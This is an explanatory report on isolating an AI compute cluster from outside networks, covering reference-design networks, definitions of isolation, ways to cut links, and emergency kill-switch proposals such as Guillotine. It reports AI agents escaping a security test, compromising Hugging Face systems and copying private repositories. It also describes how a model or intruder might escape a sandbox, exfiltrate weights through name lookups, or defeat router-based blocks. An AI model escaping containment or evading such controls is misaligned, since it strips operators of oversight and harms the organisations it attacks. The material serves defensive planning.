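# Isolating an AI compute cluster from outside networks while keeping management access

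## The networks of an AI cluster and why one might disconnect it

An AI cluster is a large group of servers with AI chips, joined by fast internal networks so that operators can use the whole group as one machine to train or run AI models. Isolating a cluster means cutting every working path between it and outside networks, including the internet, cloud providers, the owner's offices and other data centers. This is meant to stop data or commands from passing between the cluster and those networks while still letting operators monitor and control the machines and examine what happened on them.

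A large AI cluster has several networks, which engineers build for different jobs and often buy from different suppliers. More than one of them may have its own connection out of the building, so unplugging one cable will not usually isolate the cluster.

Few owners publish the wiring of their clusters. The best public substitute is a reference design, a manufacturer's tested plan that buyers copy and adapt. NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, published one in April for a cluster it sells as the DGX SuperPOD. The building block is a server, which NVIDIA calls a system, with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the AI work. Seventy-two systems make a "scalable unit". NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, one chapter of the design, concentrates on eight such units, or 576 systems and 4,608 GPUs. The largest AI sites are many times bigger, but NVIDIA describes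 the design as a twin of the company's main research machine. The buyer owns and runs the cluster, and so decides what it connects to.

NVIDIA wrote these documents for people who want to connect a cluster. Their bearing on how to disconnect one is a matter of inference.

### From the chips outward

NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, joins the eight GPUs inside each server. The compute fabric is a network of switches that connects the servers, so that GPUs in different servers can exchange the results of their calculations. In the reference design, the fabric uses InfiniBand, a networking technology from supercomputing, and each connection runs at 800 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's parts list, *Major Components*, includes 64 leaf switches, which the servers plug into, and 36 spine switches, which connect the leaf switches to one another. Connecting the servers to the leaf switches takes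 4,608 cables, and connecting the leaf switches to the spine switches takes another 4,608.

The compute fabric is large, but it is the easiest of the networks to plan for in a disconnection because it needs no outside connection and is designed without an uplink. It also keeps working when the outside links are down, so a training job that already has its data and software on site could continue for days in a fully isolated cluster. An operator who wants the job to stop has to stop it separately.

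The storage network brings training data to the servers and takes away checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that the software saves at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. The storage at the far end of this network therefore holds what an intruder would most want to steal. Designers separate the storage network from the compute fabric mostly for speed. According to *DualPath* (2026), a research paper on storage bottlenecks in running language models, the separation stops bulk reads and writes from interfering with the traffic between GPUs. Because engineers designed this separation for performance, it may or may not help with security.

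In the reference design, the storage network runs on Ethernet, the ordinary standard for wired networks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes a single physical Ethernet layer that carries both storage and in-band management traffic, with software keeping the two apart. The parts list nonetheless counts their switches separately, with 20 leaf and 12 spine switches for storage and 6 leaf and 2 spine switches for in-band management. NVIDIA warns that the list is only representative and that the buyer must settle it for the actual site. So nobody can tell from the published plan alone which switches would carry which traffic in a given building, and someone has to inspect the site to find out.

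### The two management networks

In-band management is administration over the networks that carry the cluster's ordinary work. Administrators use it to install operating systems on the servers and to run the scheduler, the program that decides whose job runs where. Users also log in over these networks. The reference design sets aside ten control servers for this management software.

The same network is the cluster's main connection to the outside. NVIDIA lists internet access among its functions, along with setting up servers and moving data. *Network Fabrics*, NVIDIA's chapter on the wiring, adds that the cluster's own services use this network to reach code repositories, outside data sources and NVIDIA's online catalog of software packages. If an operator cuts this connection, jobs that download a package when they start will fail, and users who work from elsewhere will lose their sessions.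 The scheduler and control servers inside the boundary can keep working, provided that nothing they depend on, such as a login service, is outside it.

Out-of-band management is administration over a separate network that still works when the main network or a server's operating system does not. It relies on a small computer inside each server called a management controller, or baseboard management controller (BMC), which can power the server on or off and show its console regardless of the operating system's state. Each system in the reference design has at least two of these controllers, one for the server and one for its BlueField network card, which is itself a small computer. This gives a total of at least 1,152 controllers across 576 systems. The out-of-band network also connects to the management ports of the InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, the storage appliances, the power shelves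 and each rack's power distribution units.

The management network doesn't need to carry much data. The switches closest to the equipment have 48 ports at one gigabit per second, compared with 800 gigabits per second on the compute fabric. But whoever controls this network can, in principle, turn off nearly anything in the cluster. That makes it the obvious connection for an operator to keep in an emergency, and also the most dangerous one to leave open to an unauthorized person.

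In its plan, NVIDIA encourages buyers to give the out-of-band network a separate uplink so that administrators can still get in when the main one fails. This is sound advice for reliability, but it also means that a cluster built to the plan stays reachable from outside after somebody cuts the main uplink.

NVIDIA calls the out-of-band network "physically and logically isolated" from the production networks, but the same chapter describes storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic as virtual networks over a common physical one. The technique, VXLAN, wraps each network's traffic in labeled packets so that the networks can share switches without their traffic mixing. It is widely used and works, but the separation depends on configuration, so a mistake or an intruder who changes the switch settings could connect the networks. On a strict definition, physically separate networks share no active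 equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, and virtual networks on shared switches do not meet it.

Other manuals use different names. Engineers call traffic between servers "east-west" and traffic in and out of them "north-south". NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, which covers larger sites for cloud providers, calls the compute fabric the "cluster interconnect network", the main network for storage and general access the "tenant access network", and the out-of-band network the "secure management network".

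### The building and the road outside

A data center has its own control network for power, cooling and doors. Computer engineers tend to forget about it because other people install and maintain it. NVIDIA doesn't include it in the product, so the buyer has to supply the building management system and integrate it with the cluster.

Integration between the computing and building systems is hard to avoid. A rack of eight systems draws about 225 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, so the 72 racks that such a layout needs would draw some 16 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the systems come only in a liquid-cooled version, so the computers have to stop soon after the coolant does. Operators therefore want the building and computing systems to share information, and some sites link them closely. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) described the plan for a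 British supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs. Its infrastructure management system keeps one database of equipment, with links to the building's space, power and cooling and to the cluster's compute, storage and networking. Such a system makes a site easier to run and, in this case, helps the university count its carbon emissions, but it can also leave only a connection or two between a pump controller and a server.

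A WAN uplink is a wide-area link that joins the cluster's site to a carrier, a cloud network or another site. Egress is traffic that leaves the cluster for an outside network. A border router is a device through which the cluster's recorded outside traffic passes, though the records may be incomplete.

NVIDIA's reference design connects the cluster to the buyer's own network at three points: a main uplink, an uplink for out-of-band management only, and a file server for users' home directories. The main uplink carries the default route, which is the path traffic takes when the switches have no more specific route to its destination. At this edge, the cluster and the buyer's network exchange information about which addresses they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which also routes traffic between networks on the internet. The design leaves the buyer to decide how many carriers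 serve the site and which routers they connect through.

The file server is easy to overlook as a possible connection to outside networks. NVIDIA notes that buyers often use servers they already have. If one of those also serves the company's office computers, it connects to both the cluster and the office network, and would stay connected to both after the two uplinks were closed. Whether it would pass data between them depends on how the owner has set it up.

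Some clusters need links to other sites. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, for example, planned for Isambard-AI to move data to other national facilities and to storage in public clouds. Even a private link that never touches the internet makes the cluster's isolation depend on the site at the other end. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI developers with very high security needs, allows a network with no connection to outside networks to span several distant facilities over encrypted links, as long as every facility meets the same requirements. The most sensitive zones, which hold the model weights, must each stay within a single building. It seems right to treat a sister site as either part of the isolated network, in which case its own uplinks also need to be cut, or an outside network, in which case the link to it needs to be cut.

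### Why disconnect, and why the question became pressing

An operator might disconnect a cluster to stop data from leaving it, such as model weights, private training data, or attack traffic that software inside the cluster is sending to other people's machines. The operator might also want to block commands from a remote intruder using stolen accounts. Disconnection does both at once, and it works even if nobody knows which program is responsible, as may be the case in the first hours of an incident.

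Cutting the power is simpler than isolating the cluster, and is sometimes the right choice. But a server that loses power also loses the contents of its memory, including the list of programs that were running and much of the evidence of what they were doing. Isolation preserves that evidence for examination, but it also leaves those programs running on full power, and they may still do damage inside the cluster.

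Until July 2026, disconnecting a cluster was a question for security teams worried about human intruders. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had broken out of an internal security test that should have kept them off the internet and had compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later said they also copied four private code repositories. No person had directed the intrusion, which OpenAI called a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

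On July 20, the day after an internal alert, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from workloads in the research environment where it ran such tests. Its staff also deleted private links from that environment to a service that fetched web pages for it, and added controls to prevent the creation of new entry points from the internet. These configuration changes closed off one environment, which is far less than isolating a cluster, and they came twelve days after the agents behind the intrusion had reached the internet. They are still a documented case of an AI company cutting outbound access in an emergency, and even this limited cut involved several separate paths. OpenAI has since built more controls between its riskier workloads and the internet, aiming to ensure that one compromised component is not enough to get out.

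Politicians reacted within days. Two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and the bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The example cluster

An invented site helps to make the problem concrete. The example cluster, as it is convenient to call it, occupies one building and follows the reference design inside. No real company owns it, and its faults are ordinary ones. Two border routers handle its recorded outside traffic. These are its connections across the boundary:

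| Connection | What it joins | On the operator's diagrams? |
|---|---|---|
| Four carrier circuits | The border routers and the internet, two circuits to each router | Yes |
| One private link | A border router and a sister site of the same company | Yes |
| One gateway | Administrators' computers and the out-of-band network | Yes |
| One cellular modem | The cooling plant and a mobile phone network | No |

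The supplier of the cooling plant fitted the modem so that its technicians could check the pumps without a site visit. Nobody told the network team, and the modem has no outside cable that the team could trace.

The modem on the pump matters mainly because the cooling controllers connect to other networks. They connect to the building network so that the building's staff can see temperatures, and the building network connects to the out-of-band network so that the cluster's administrators can see them too. This creates a chain from a public phone network, through the cooling controllers and the building network, to the out-of-band network, where the management controllers are. Whether anything could travel the whole chain depends on the settings at each connection. The modem is a hidden connection, meaning a working path to the outside that is missing from the operator's records or from the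 isolation plan. If the operator shut down all four carrier circuits and the private link, the diagrams would show the gateway as the only remaining way in and would omit the modem.

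## What counts as isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, jointly published CI Fortify in July as advice to operators of power, water and similar services. CI Fortify distinguishes separation, which means that a network has its own infrastructure, from isolation, which means that the operator can disconnect the network and keep it running. Engineers often use "separate" and "isolated" interchangeably.

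A network can have physical separation without isolation, or the reverse. Two networks that share no switch are physically separate, but a single cable can connect them. Two virtual networks on one switch may currently have no route between them but still share that hardware. The Directorate regards physical separation as a prerequisite for physical isolation, the strongest kind of isolation. This is probably because an operator who unplugs a shared router cuts off both networks, while one who leaves it running has to trust its settings.

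CI Fortify treats isolation as an ability that an operator builds and tests in advance. For an AI cluster, it helps to use the word for the resulting state, in which every outside path is cut, because someone has to confirm that state during an incident. The ability to keep running still matters. *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, an iTnews article on the CI Fortify advice, gives three months as the target for running an essential service while disconnected. A power company's customers need electricity throughout, but the owner of an AI cluster may be content to let its jobs stop. In that case, only the cooling and the systems that control and monitor the machines must keep running. This is easier, but the operator can still fail if the control software depends on an outside source for its clock or security certificates.

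### Paths between the cluster and the outside

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. Let every device be a node and every working connection an edge, whether it runs over copper, glass or radio. C is the set of devices in the cluster and O is everything outside. R is the set of retained links, the connections that the operator deliberately leaves working for management, monitoring or investigation. A path is any unbroken chain of edges, however many devices it passes through. If G is the whole graph, and G − R is the same graph without the retained links, then:

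- Full isolation: G contains no path between C and O.
- Partial isolation: G contains such a path, but G − R does not. Every path between C and O passes through R, so removing R would leave the two unconnected.

The definition concerns paths, so it includes devices that belong to neither the cluster nor the outside world. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It reasonably leaves the controls for power and cooling to a separate project, but an operator who drew the graph from those four zones alone would miss the cooling plant and any path through it.

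The operator also has to fix R, the list of retained links, in advance and keep it short. If R could include any link, every network would count as partially isolated, since removing all its outside links would disconnect it. A claim of partial isolation therefore means little without the list. The definition doesn't cover who can use a retained link or what they can do with it, and an intruder who gains access to one may still control the cluster.

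Whether a connection counts as "working" depends on which of two graphs an operator draws. The configured graph has an edge wherever traffic can pass under the current settings. The physical graph also has edges where traffic could pass if somebody changed the settings. Blocking a port on a router removes an edge only from the configured graph, while pulling out the cable removes it from both.

Official guidance differs on which graph to use. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for industrial plants from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), allows an operator to isolate a site either by disconnecting it physically or by changing network rules, as long as the device that enforces the rules is secure and up to date. The Directorate calls blocks based on network rules "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a stopgap. For an AI cluster,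 the choice should depend on the threat. If an intruder or an AI agent may have gained control of the network equipment, the operator should use the physical graph, because the equipment's settings are no longer good evidence of isolation.

### The example cluster

The example cluster has seven links to the outside, but its diagrams omit one, the modem on the cooling plant. Suppose the operator has chosen to keep only the link through the administrators' gateway, and the settings between the modem and the out-of-band network let traffic through.

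| Links closed | According to the diagrams | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| None | Connected by six links | Connected by seven links |
| The carrier circuits and the private link | Partial isolation, with only the gateway open | Not isolated, with the gateway and the modem open |
| Those five and the gateway | Full isolation | Not isolated, with the modem open |

The cluster is partially isolated if nothing joins C to O once R is removed. The diagrams show no remaining connection, but in the building the modem still connects the phone network to the out-of-band network without passing through the gateway, so the cluster is not even partially isolated. Closing the gateway would lock out the administrators and leave the modem working.

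Omitting a working link from a network diagram is a more serious mistake than including one that was removed years ago. The omission may lead the operator to declare the cluster isolated when it isn't, while the outdated link only wastes an hour of searching. Records can therefore help show that a cluster is connected, but they can't establish on their own that it is isolated.

A cut anywhere along the modem's chain would break the path between the servers and the phone network. If the operator cuts the link between the building network and the out-of-band network, the servers meet the definition. But someone on the phone network could still reach the cooling controllers, and the servers can't run for long without coolant. It is safer to count the cooling plant as part of C and disconnect the modem itself. The Directorate similarly advises operators to manage cooling, backup power and physical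 security from their most critical networks.

### One-way links

Because some links carry data in only one direction, links should be drawn as arrows instead of lines. An ordinary link has two arrows, one each way, and a data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, has one. A path must follow the arrows. The cluster is isolated outward if no path leads from C to O, isolated inward if no path leads from O to C, and fully isolated if both conditions hold. For partial isolation, every path between C and O, in either direction, must pass through R.

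An owner needs outward isolation to keep model weights from leaving the cluster and inward isolation to stop an intruder's commands from reaching it.

A link is still two-way if its firewall permits only outgoing connections. The NCSC explains that firewalls that keep track of connections let in the replies to approved requests, and those replies are incoming data. Hardware is a better way to enforce one-way flow, although NIST's glossary entry for *one-way transfer device*, the formal name for a data diode, allows for "varying degrees of assurance". Two diodes pointing in opposite directions make the link two-way again. The NCSC advises against using such a pair with ordinary software on the protected side to process the incoming data.

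The NCSC describes three isolation strategies. Full isolation removes all of a site's external connections. Partial isolation keeps only links that hardware restricts to one direction, such as a diode that sends out logs. The third strategy isolates a single service, for example by suspending a supplier's remote access after the supplier has had a break-in. This may be the right response to a small problem, but it doesn't isolate the site because ordinary connections stay open.

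### Segmentation, air gaps, sandboxes and power-off

Segmentation means dividing a network into smaller networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2012) pairs it with segregation, which means setting and enforcing rules about which machines may communicate. Both reduce the number of network paths and put controls on those that remain. Neither has to remove every path, so a well-segmented cluster may still have an internet connection. Segmentation makes a cluster easier to isolate later because there are fewer connections to cut.

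Even specialists mix up segmentation and isolation. When iTnews asked Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the Directorate, whether its advice meant full "air gapping", she answered "Yes, segmentation", then described disconnecting completely from external networks, which is isolation.

"Air gap" has a standard definition that few people follow. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where people move data only by hand, such as by carrying a disk from one computer to the other. A cluster would meet this definition if every cable and radio were unplugged, but not if it were isolated by router settings. The glossary entry for NIST's *logical perimeter* gives another official definition, in which the air gap is the point where a person reviews a system's output before it goes further,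 even if a cable connects the two sides.

Manufacturers and standards writers use "air gap" even more loosely. Cisco's guide *Out of band best practices* (2025) recommends that management networks be "air-gapped", then explains how staff and outside partners should connect to them remotely over encrypted links. Such a network is protected but still connected to the outside. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the term to the zones that hold model weights, although software and requests to the model can cross their boundary over the network. An operator who reads that a product or site has an air gap should ask which connections remain.

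A sandbox is a confined workspace that software creates on a computer, usually to run code that isn't fully trusted. Guo and Tomlinson note that developers of AI agents widely use sandboxes, and warn that code may break out into the computer underneath. That computer keeps all its edges in the graph, so only software separates the confined program from the outside world. OpenAI described the environment for its July test as isolated from the internet in this sense, and its models got around the controls. If the cluster itself is isolated, a program that escapes its sandbox might reach the rest of C, but it has no path to O.

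Turning the servers off is also different from isolating them, and it may not close every path. Each server's management controller stays on and connected to the out-of-band network, so someone outside could still have a path to the controllers, which can start the servers. Cutting power to the racks would stop the controllers too, but the operators would then lose access to the machines.

### Cases with a clear answer

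A cluster is not isolated if its firewall blocks everything except name lookups, the requests that turn the name of a website or server into a numerical address. An operator might leave these open because so much software fails without them. But a program inside the cluster can use a lookup to send text of its choosing to a server outside, and the answer brings text back, so data can move in both directions. The channel breaks isolation even though it is slow and was designed for something else.

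The remedy for lookups is a name server inside the cluster that holds the cluster's own names and never queries another server. If it forwards the lookups it can't answer, the path to the outside still exists, with one more node in it. Adding lookups to R doesn't save the claim either, because ordinary programs would be using the link for their own work. The Australian Signals Directorate lists name lookup among the shared services that can interfere with isolation, along with logins, storage and backups, and tells operators to build local replacements.

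A cluster whose only outside connection is an outward data diode is isolated for inbound traffic but not for outbound. If the operator has named the diode as a retained link for monitoring, the cluster is partially isolated.

That may not be enough for an owner whose main worry is theft of the weights, because the definition takes no account of a link's data rate. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. They could leave through the diode in about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware that limits the outward data rate from the zones holding the weights, so that copying them would be impractically slow. This method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output that has to leave, and the standard calls for other controls where they aren't.

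### Cases that need a decision

Some companies train one model in several data centers at once. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables. As with any sister site, the operator must count the other buildings as part of either C or O. Counting them as part of O means cutting the fiber, which ends the shared training job, but if they are part of C, one forgotten modem at any site breaks the isolation of all of them. Once the operator has chosen, the definition determines whether the cluster is isolated.

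An encrypted tunnel across a carrier's network is harder to classify. The cluster's packets pass through the carrier's routers, which belong to O. If each router counts as a node, a path leads out of the cluster and the cluster is not isolated. If the whole tunnel counts as a single edge between two parts of C, it never crosses the boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate takes the second view for services that can't avoid using a carrier, and speaks of "effective isolation" through strong encryption. It requires that a dedicated device do the encrypting, that the side facing the carrier handle only tunnel traffic, and that administrators manage the device only from the protected network.

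Even then, the carrier can cut the link, and it can see when traffic flows and how much. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, but lists as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against the most capable states. An operator who leaves a tunnel running should say that the isolation depends on encryption. An operator worried about attacks from those states has good reason to shut the tunnel down.

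A cloud provider may share a switch between two customers, with a virtual network for each. No path joins the customers on the configured graph, but the switch has edges to both on the physical graph. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for networking* (2026) describes virtual networks as suitable for dividing networks within one security domain, meaning systems under the same security policy. An organization that uses them between different domains accepts a risk and has to add further controls. CI Fortify advises against using them between domains at all. Another customer is a different domain, so the cluster isn't isolated under CI Fortify's rule. The provider probably also manages the switch over its own network, which would add a path that the customer may be unable to see or close.

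Staff who carry drives in and out create no edge, because a person is not a working connection. A cluster can therefore be fully isolated while data crosses its boundary every day, and Shirey expressly allows for this in defining an air gap. The weights that would take 93 days to send over a slow link could fit on one portable drive that someone carries out in a pocket. It still makes more sense to leave drives out of the definition and control them separately, because if everyone who might carry a drive counted as an edge, no staffed site would be isolated. Drives will probably matter more after isolation, because software updates have no other way in. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that infected drives become a greater risk at that point, and that the machines that check drives for malicious code may stop receiving updates.

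## Cutting the external links

An operator can cut a link by changing a router's settings or by physically disconnecting the cable. The operator can change the settings in seconds from anywhere, but an intruder with the same access can undo the change just as quickly. Unplugging a cable requires someone in the building, but an intruder can't reconnect it remotely.

The table compares five methods, from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates that assume the operator has prepared everything and has a technician on site.

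| Method | What it stops | Time to act | Who can reverse it, and from where | If the router is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access list | Packets that match its rules | Seconds | Any router administrator, remotely | An intruder can add exceptions |
| Withdrawn or black-holed route | Traffic in the direction that the route served | Seconds on site, minutes across the internet | Any router administrator, remotely | An intruder can restore the route or build a tunnel |
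| Disabled port | All traffic on one link | Seconds | Any router administrator, remotely | An intruder can turn the port back on |
| Removed optic or cable | All traffic on one link | Minutes | Someone at the rack with the part | That link stays dead, but others may work |
| Physical disconnect switch | All traffic on every link wired through it | Seconds | Whoever can operate the switch | The links stay dead if the router can't operate the switch |

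### Changing the router's settings

An access list is a set of rules a router uses to pass or drop packets based on their addresses, port numbers and protocols. The NCSC treats access lists and route filters as the minimum control between two zones of an industrial network. The operator can prepare a list that drops all traffic in both directions, then apply it to every outside port in an emergency. A common mistake is to cover only IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, which lets IPv6 traffic through. Operators also often overlook that, on many routers, the list doesn't apply to packets the router itself creates.

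A route specifies where a router sends packets, and inbound and outbound traffic need separate routes. If the operator withdraws the cluster's BGP announcements, networks on the internet stop sending packets to it, usually within minutes. Packets can still leave because the cluster's default route points to the carrier, so a program that needs no reply could keep sending data out. The operator has to remove the default route to stop this, or replace it with a black hole, a route that discards matching packets. Routers follow the most specific route available, so a black hole on the default route won't stop traffic that has a narrower route, such as one to a sister site.

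Missing routes can disconnect a very large system. When Facebook's routes disappeared in October 2021, Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* described the effect from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from its data centers. In June 2025, a routine update accidentally removed every route from many of the cloud-hosted GPU servers behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35% and that full recovery took more than 15 hours. Nobody was trying to get around the missing routes in either case, so these accidents are weak evidence of how well removing routes would stop an intruder.

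Disabling a port turns off the link and stops all traffic on it, so there are no rules to get wrong. The carrier's equipment at the far end will normally detect that the link is down. But one command turns the port back on, and a restart may do the same if the administrator didn't save the change.

All three methods are administrative controls, meaning blocks made by configuration, and they are only as trustworthy as the router that applies them. There is good evidence that skilled intruders target routers. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and agencies in a dozen other countries, describes intruders who changed access lists to admit their own addresses, added routes and built tunnels. Some of their activity appeared in the logs as if it came from local addresses. If an operator applies an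 emergency block to a router compromised in this way, the router could accept the command and still leave a path open.

Restarting the router may not help. In September 2025, CISA ordered US federal agencies to act against an attack on Cisco firewalls that persisted through restarts and system upgrades. If many routers are controlled from one console, anyone who takes over that console can restore every link at once. A 2026 order on flaws in Cisco's software for managing wide-area links required agencies to rebuild their systems if they found that an attacker had gained full control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*.

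This is the background to the Australian Signals Directorate's judgment that administrative controls are "minimally effective". The Directorate gives no failure rates, so this is expert opinion. The judgment also concerns keeping networks apart over the long term. During the first few minutes of an incident, a block that might work is better than waiting for a technician, as long as nobody counts it as isolation.

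### Interrupting the cable

An optic, or transceiver, is the plug-in module that turns a router's electrical signals into light for a fiber-optic cable. If a technician removes the optic or the cable, even a fully compromised router can't use that link. The router can still use its other links, so the technician has to disconnect every port that connects to an outside network. Locking the optics away makes the cut harder to reverse than leaving an unplugged cable next to its port.

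The delay depends mostly on where the technician is. If the site is unstaffed, the theft could be finished before a technician drives there. Turning off the border routers is faster and stops the traffic, but it erases the routers' memory, which may hold evidence of what an intruder changed. Anyone who controls the out-of-band network's power units could also turn the routers back on.

A physical disconnect switch, operated by hand or by a motor or relay, sits in the path of the cables and breaks all the connections at once. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose electromechanical switches of this kind for data centers that run dangerous AI models. The data centers' administrators would operate the switches from a console with dedicated wiring. The paper reports no tests of the design.

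A switch that physically disconnects the external links can be as fast as a router command and as hard to get around as an unplugged cable, but only if an intruder can't operate it. If it takes commands over the network it is supposed to cut, it is only another administrative control. A sensible arrangement would let authorized staff disconnect the links remotely but require someone to reconnect them by hand at the switch.

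### CI Fortify's six steps

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026) is the fullest official guidance on planning a disconnection. Agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States backed it. It is intended for industrial control systems, and its "must" statements describe good practice and don't create legal duties. iTnews pointed out that the Directorate isn't a regulator and can't enforce them.

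The advice sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the customers who depend on it most, such as military bases, and set a target for how much they need.
3. Group machines by how critical they are and how far the operator trusts them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, mobile and satellite links, and choose possible isolation points, the places where staff could cut them.
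5. Build those isolation points, and give the vital systems their own equipment so that a cut doesn't disable them.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

For the sixth step, the Directorate recommends a graduated plan, illustrated by a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own premises. The third stage cuts all connections between the control systems and other networks. The fourth cuts lower-priority connections to the control systems of other utilities, and the fifth isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage, and it must be able to carry out the last one even if it never needs to.

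The Directorate set the three-month target in its first CI Fortify guidance, published in October 2025, which also asked operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems from scratch. Heidi Hutchison, the Directorate official, told iTnews that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would hurt. The target is this long to make companies plan properly. Hutchison also called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience".

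Much of this should carry over to an AI cluster, although the paper doesn't discuss one. The fourth and fifth steps apply almost unchanged, because a forgotten supplier link is as dangerous to a cluster as to a power station. The advice to keep a paper copy of the plan does too, since staff may be unable to reach a copy on the company's file server when they need it. The second step matters less, because few AI clusters have customers who would be in danger without them. A few days of working controls and cooling may be enough for an investigation, instead of three months of full service.

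The order of the five stages is harder to apply to an AI cluster. It suits a company that expects an attack from outside and wants to reduce its exposure while doing normal business. If an AI agent or an intruder is already sending data out of a cluster, blocking remote workers will not stop this, and moving through the stages slowly gives the agent or intruder more time to send data. In that case the operator should start with the third stage.

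### Guillotine's six levels

Guillotine is a proposed hypervisor, a layer of software and hardware that confines other programs and controls what they can reach. Mickens and colleagues designed it for AI models already in use, so it does not cover training. Its six isolation levels correspond only loosely to CI Fortify's stages.

| Guillotine level | What happens | Nearest stage in CI Fortify's example |
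|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under normal supervision | None, as nothing is cut |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or logs more of them | Stages 1 to 4 |
| Severed | The model can't communicate, but its processors stay on so that staff can examine it | Stage 5 |
| Offline | All processors lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | None |
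| Decapitation | As for offline, but the cables are damaged and need replacing | None |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the equipment | None |

The electricity company cuts links to protect machines that have to keep running, whereas Guillotine treats the machines, or at least the model on them, as the danger. Half of its levels therefore go beyond disconnection to shutdown or destruction.

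Guillotine also has no level that disconnects the network cables but leaves the machines on. At the severed level, the hypervisor blocks the model's communication while the cables stay connected. The next level disconnects the cables but also turns off the processors, which erases their memory. Anyone adapting the scheme to a cluster would probably want to add a level between these two, so that operators could still examine the isolated machines.

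Seven administrators control the isolation levels from the console. Any three can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. Because three and five add up to more than seven, any group that can relax the isolation shares at least one member with any group that can tighten it, so two separate groups can't issue opposite orders. If a model or an intruder has won over four administrators, those four can't relax the isolation, and the other three can still tighten it. If five have been won over, they can relax it, and the remaining two can't restore it.

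The hypervisor software can also tighten the isolation by itself, but not relax it. This matters at night, when finding three administrators may take longer than cutting the cables. For an AI cluster, it would be reasonable to let one person on duty cut the external links, which is easy to reverse, and to require several people for a shutdown. Voting also depends on keeping the router in a locked cabinet, because otherwise a technician with a spare cable can reconnect the cluster without anyone's approval.

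### What should happen when the heartbeat stops

In Guillotine, the console and the processors running the hypervisor exchange heartbeats, which are short signals sent at regular intervals to confirm that both sides are working. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to the offline level, which disconnects the cables and turns everything off.

Without this default, an intruder or a model that disabled the console could carry on unsupervised. But heartbeats also stop for ordinary reasons, such as a crashed program or a loose cable, and a large cluster has many places where that can happen. If each of the 576 servers in NVIDIA's reference design lost its heartbeat by accident once in ten years, and one loss were enough to shut down the cluster, it would shut down about 58 times a year. An attacker could also cause an outage just by blocking the signal.

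A single outage can make many such signals fail together. Willison reports in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* that in December 2024 a new monitoring service overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's servers. The software failed in most of the company's large clusters, and nearly all of the company's services were down for four hours. If heartbeats had passed through that software and their loss had triggered a shutdown, most of the large clusters would have turned off at once.

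*The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) explains that in 2021 Facebook's smaller sites were set to withdraw their routes if they lost contact with the main data centers. This makes sense when one site has a fault, because users then go to another. But when the company's internal backbone failed, every site lost contact and withdrew its routes at the same time, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running. Remote management tools also failed, so technicians had to go to the data centers, where security procedures delayed them, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook: We Disconnected Our Data Centers From the Internet*.

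On this evidence, an automatic shutdown seems too drastic for most clusters. A milder default would disconnect the external links but leave the machines running and accessible to staff on site. A false alarm would then barely disrupt a training run, though it would still take a public service offline. The system could also wait until it had lost two heartbeats that travel by separate routes before acting. Mickens and colleagues, however, are concerned with a model that might threaten humanity. An owner who believed a model posed that risk might accept frequent outages.

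Waiting before reacting also prevents false alarms, but the safe waiting time depends on the speed of the links. In five minutes, a link running at one gigabit per second could transfer 37.5 gigabytes, which is under 4% of a one-terabyte set of model weights. At 100 gigabits per second, the full terabyte could be transferred in 80 seconds. A site with fast uplinks must therefore limit its outgoing data rate to use a long heartbeat timeout safely.

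### Services that a cluster may need from outside

A cluster can depend on outside services that people notice only when they lose access to them. Most of the services below are on the Australian Signals Directorate's list of shared services. Software licenses are not on that list, but they can cause the same problem in an AI cluster.

| Service | What may fail without it | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
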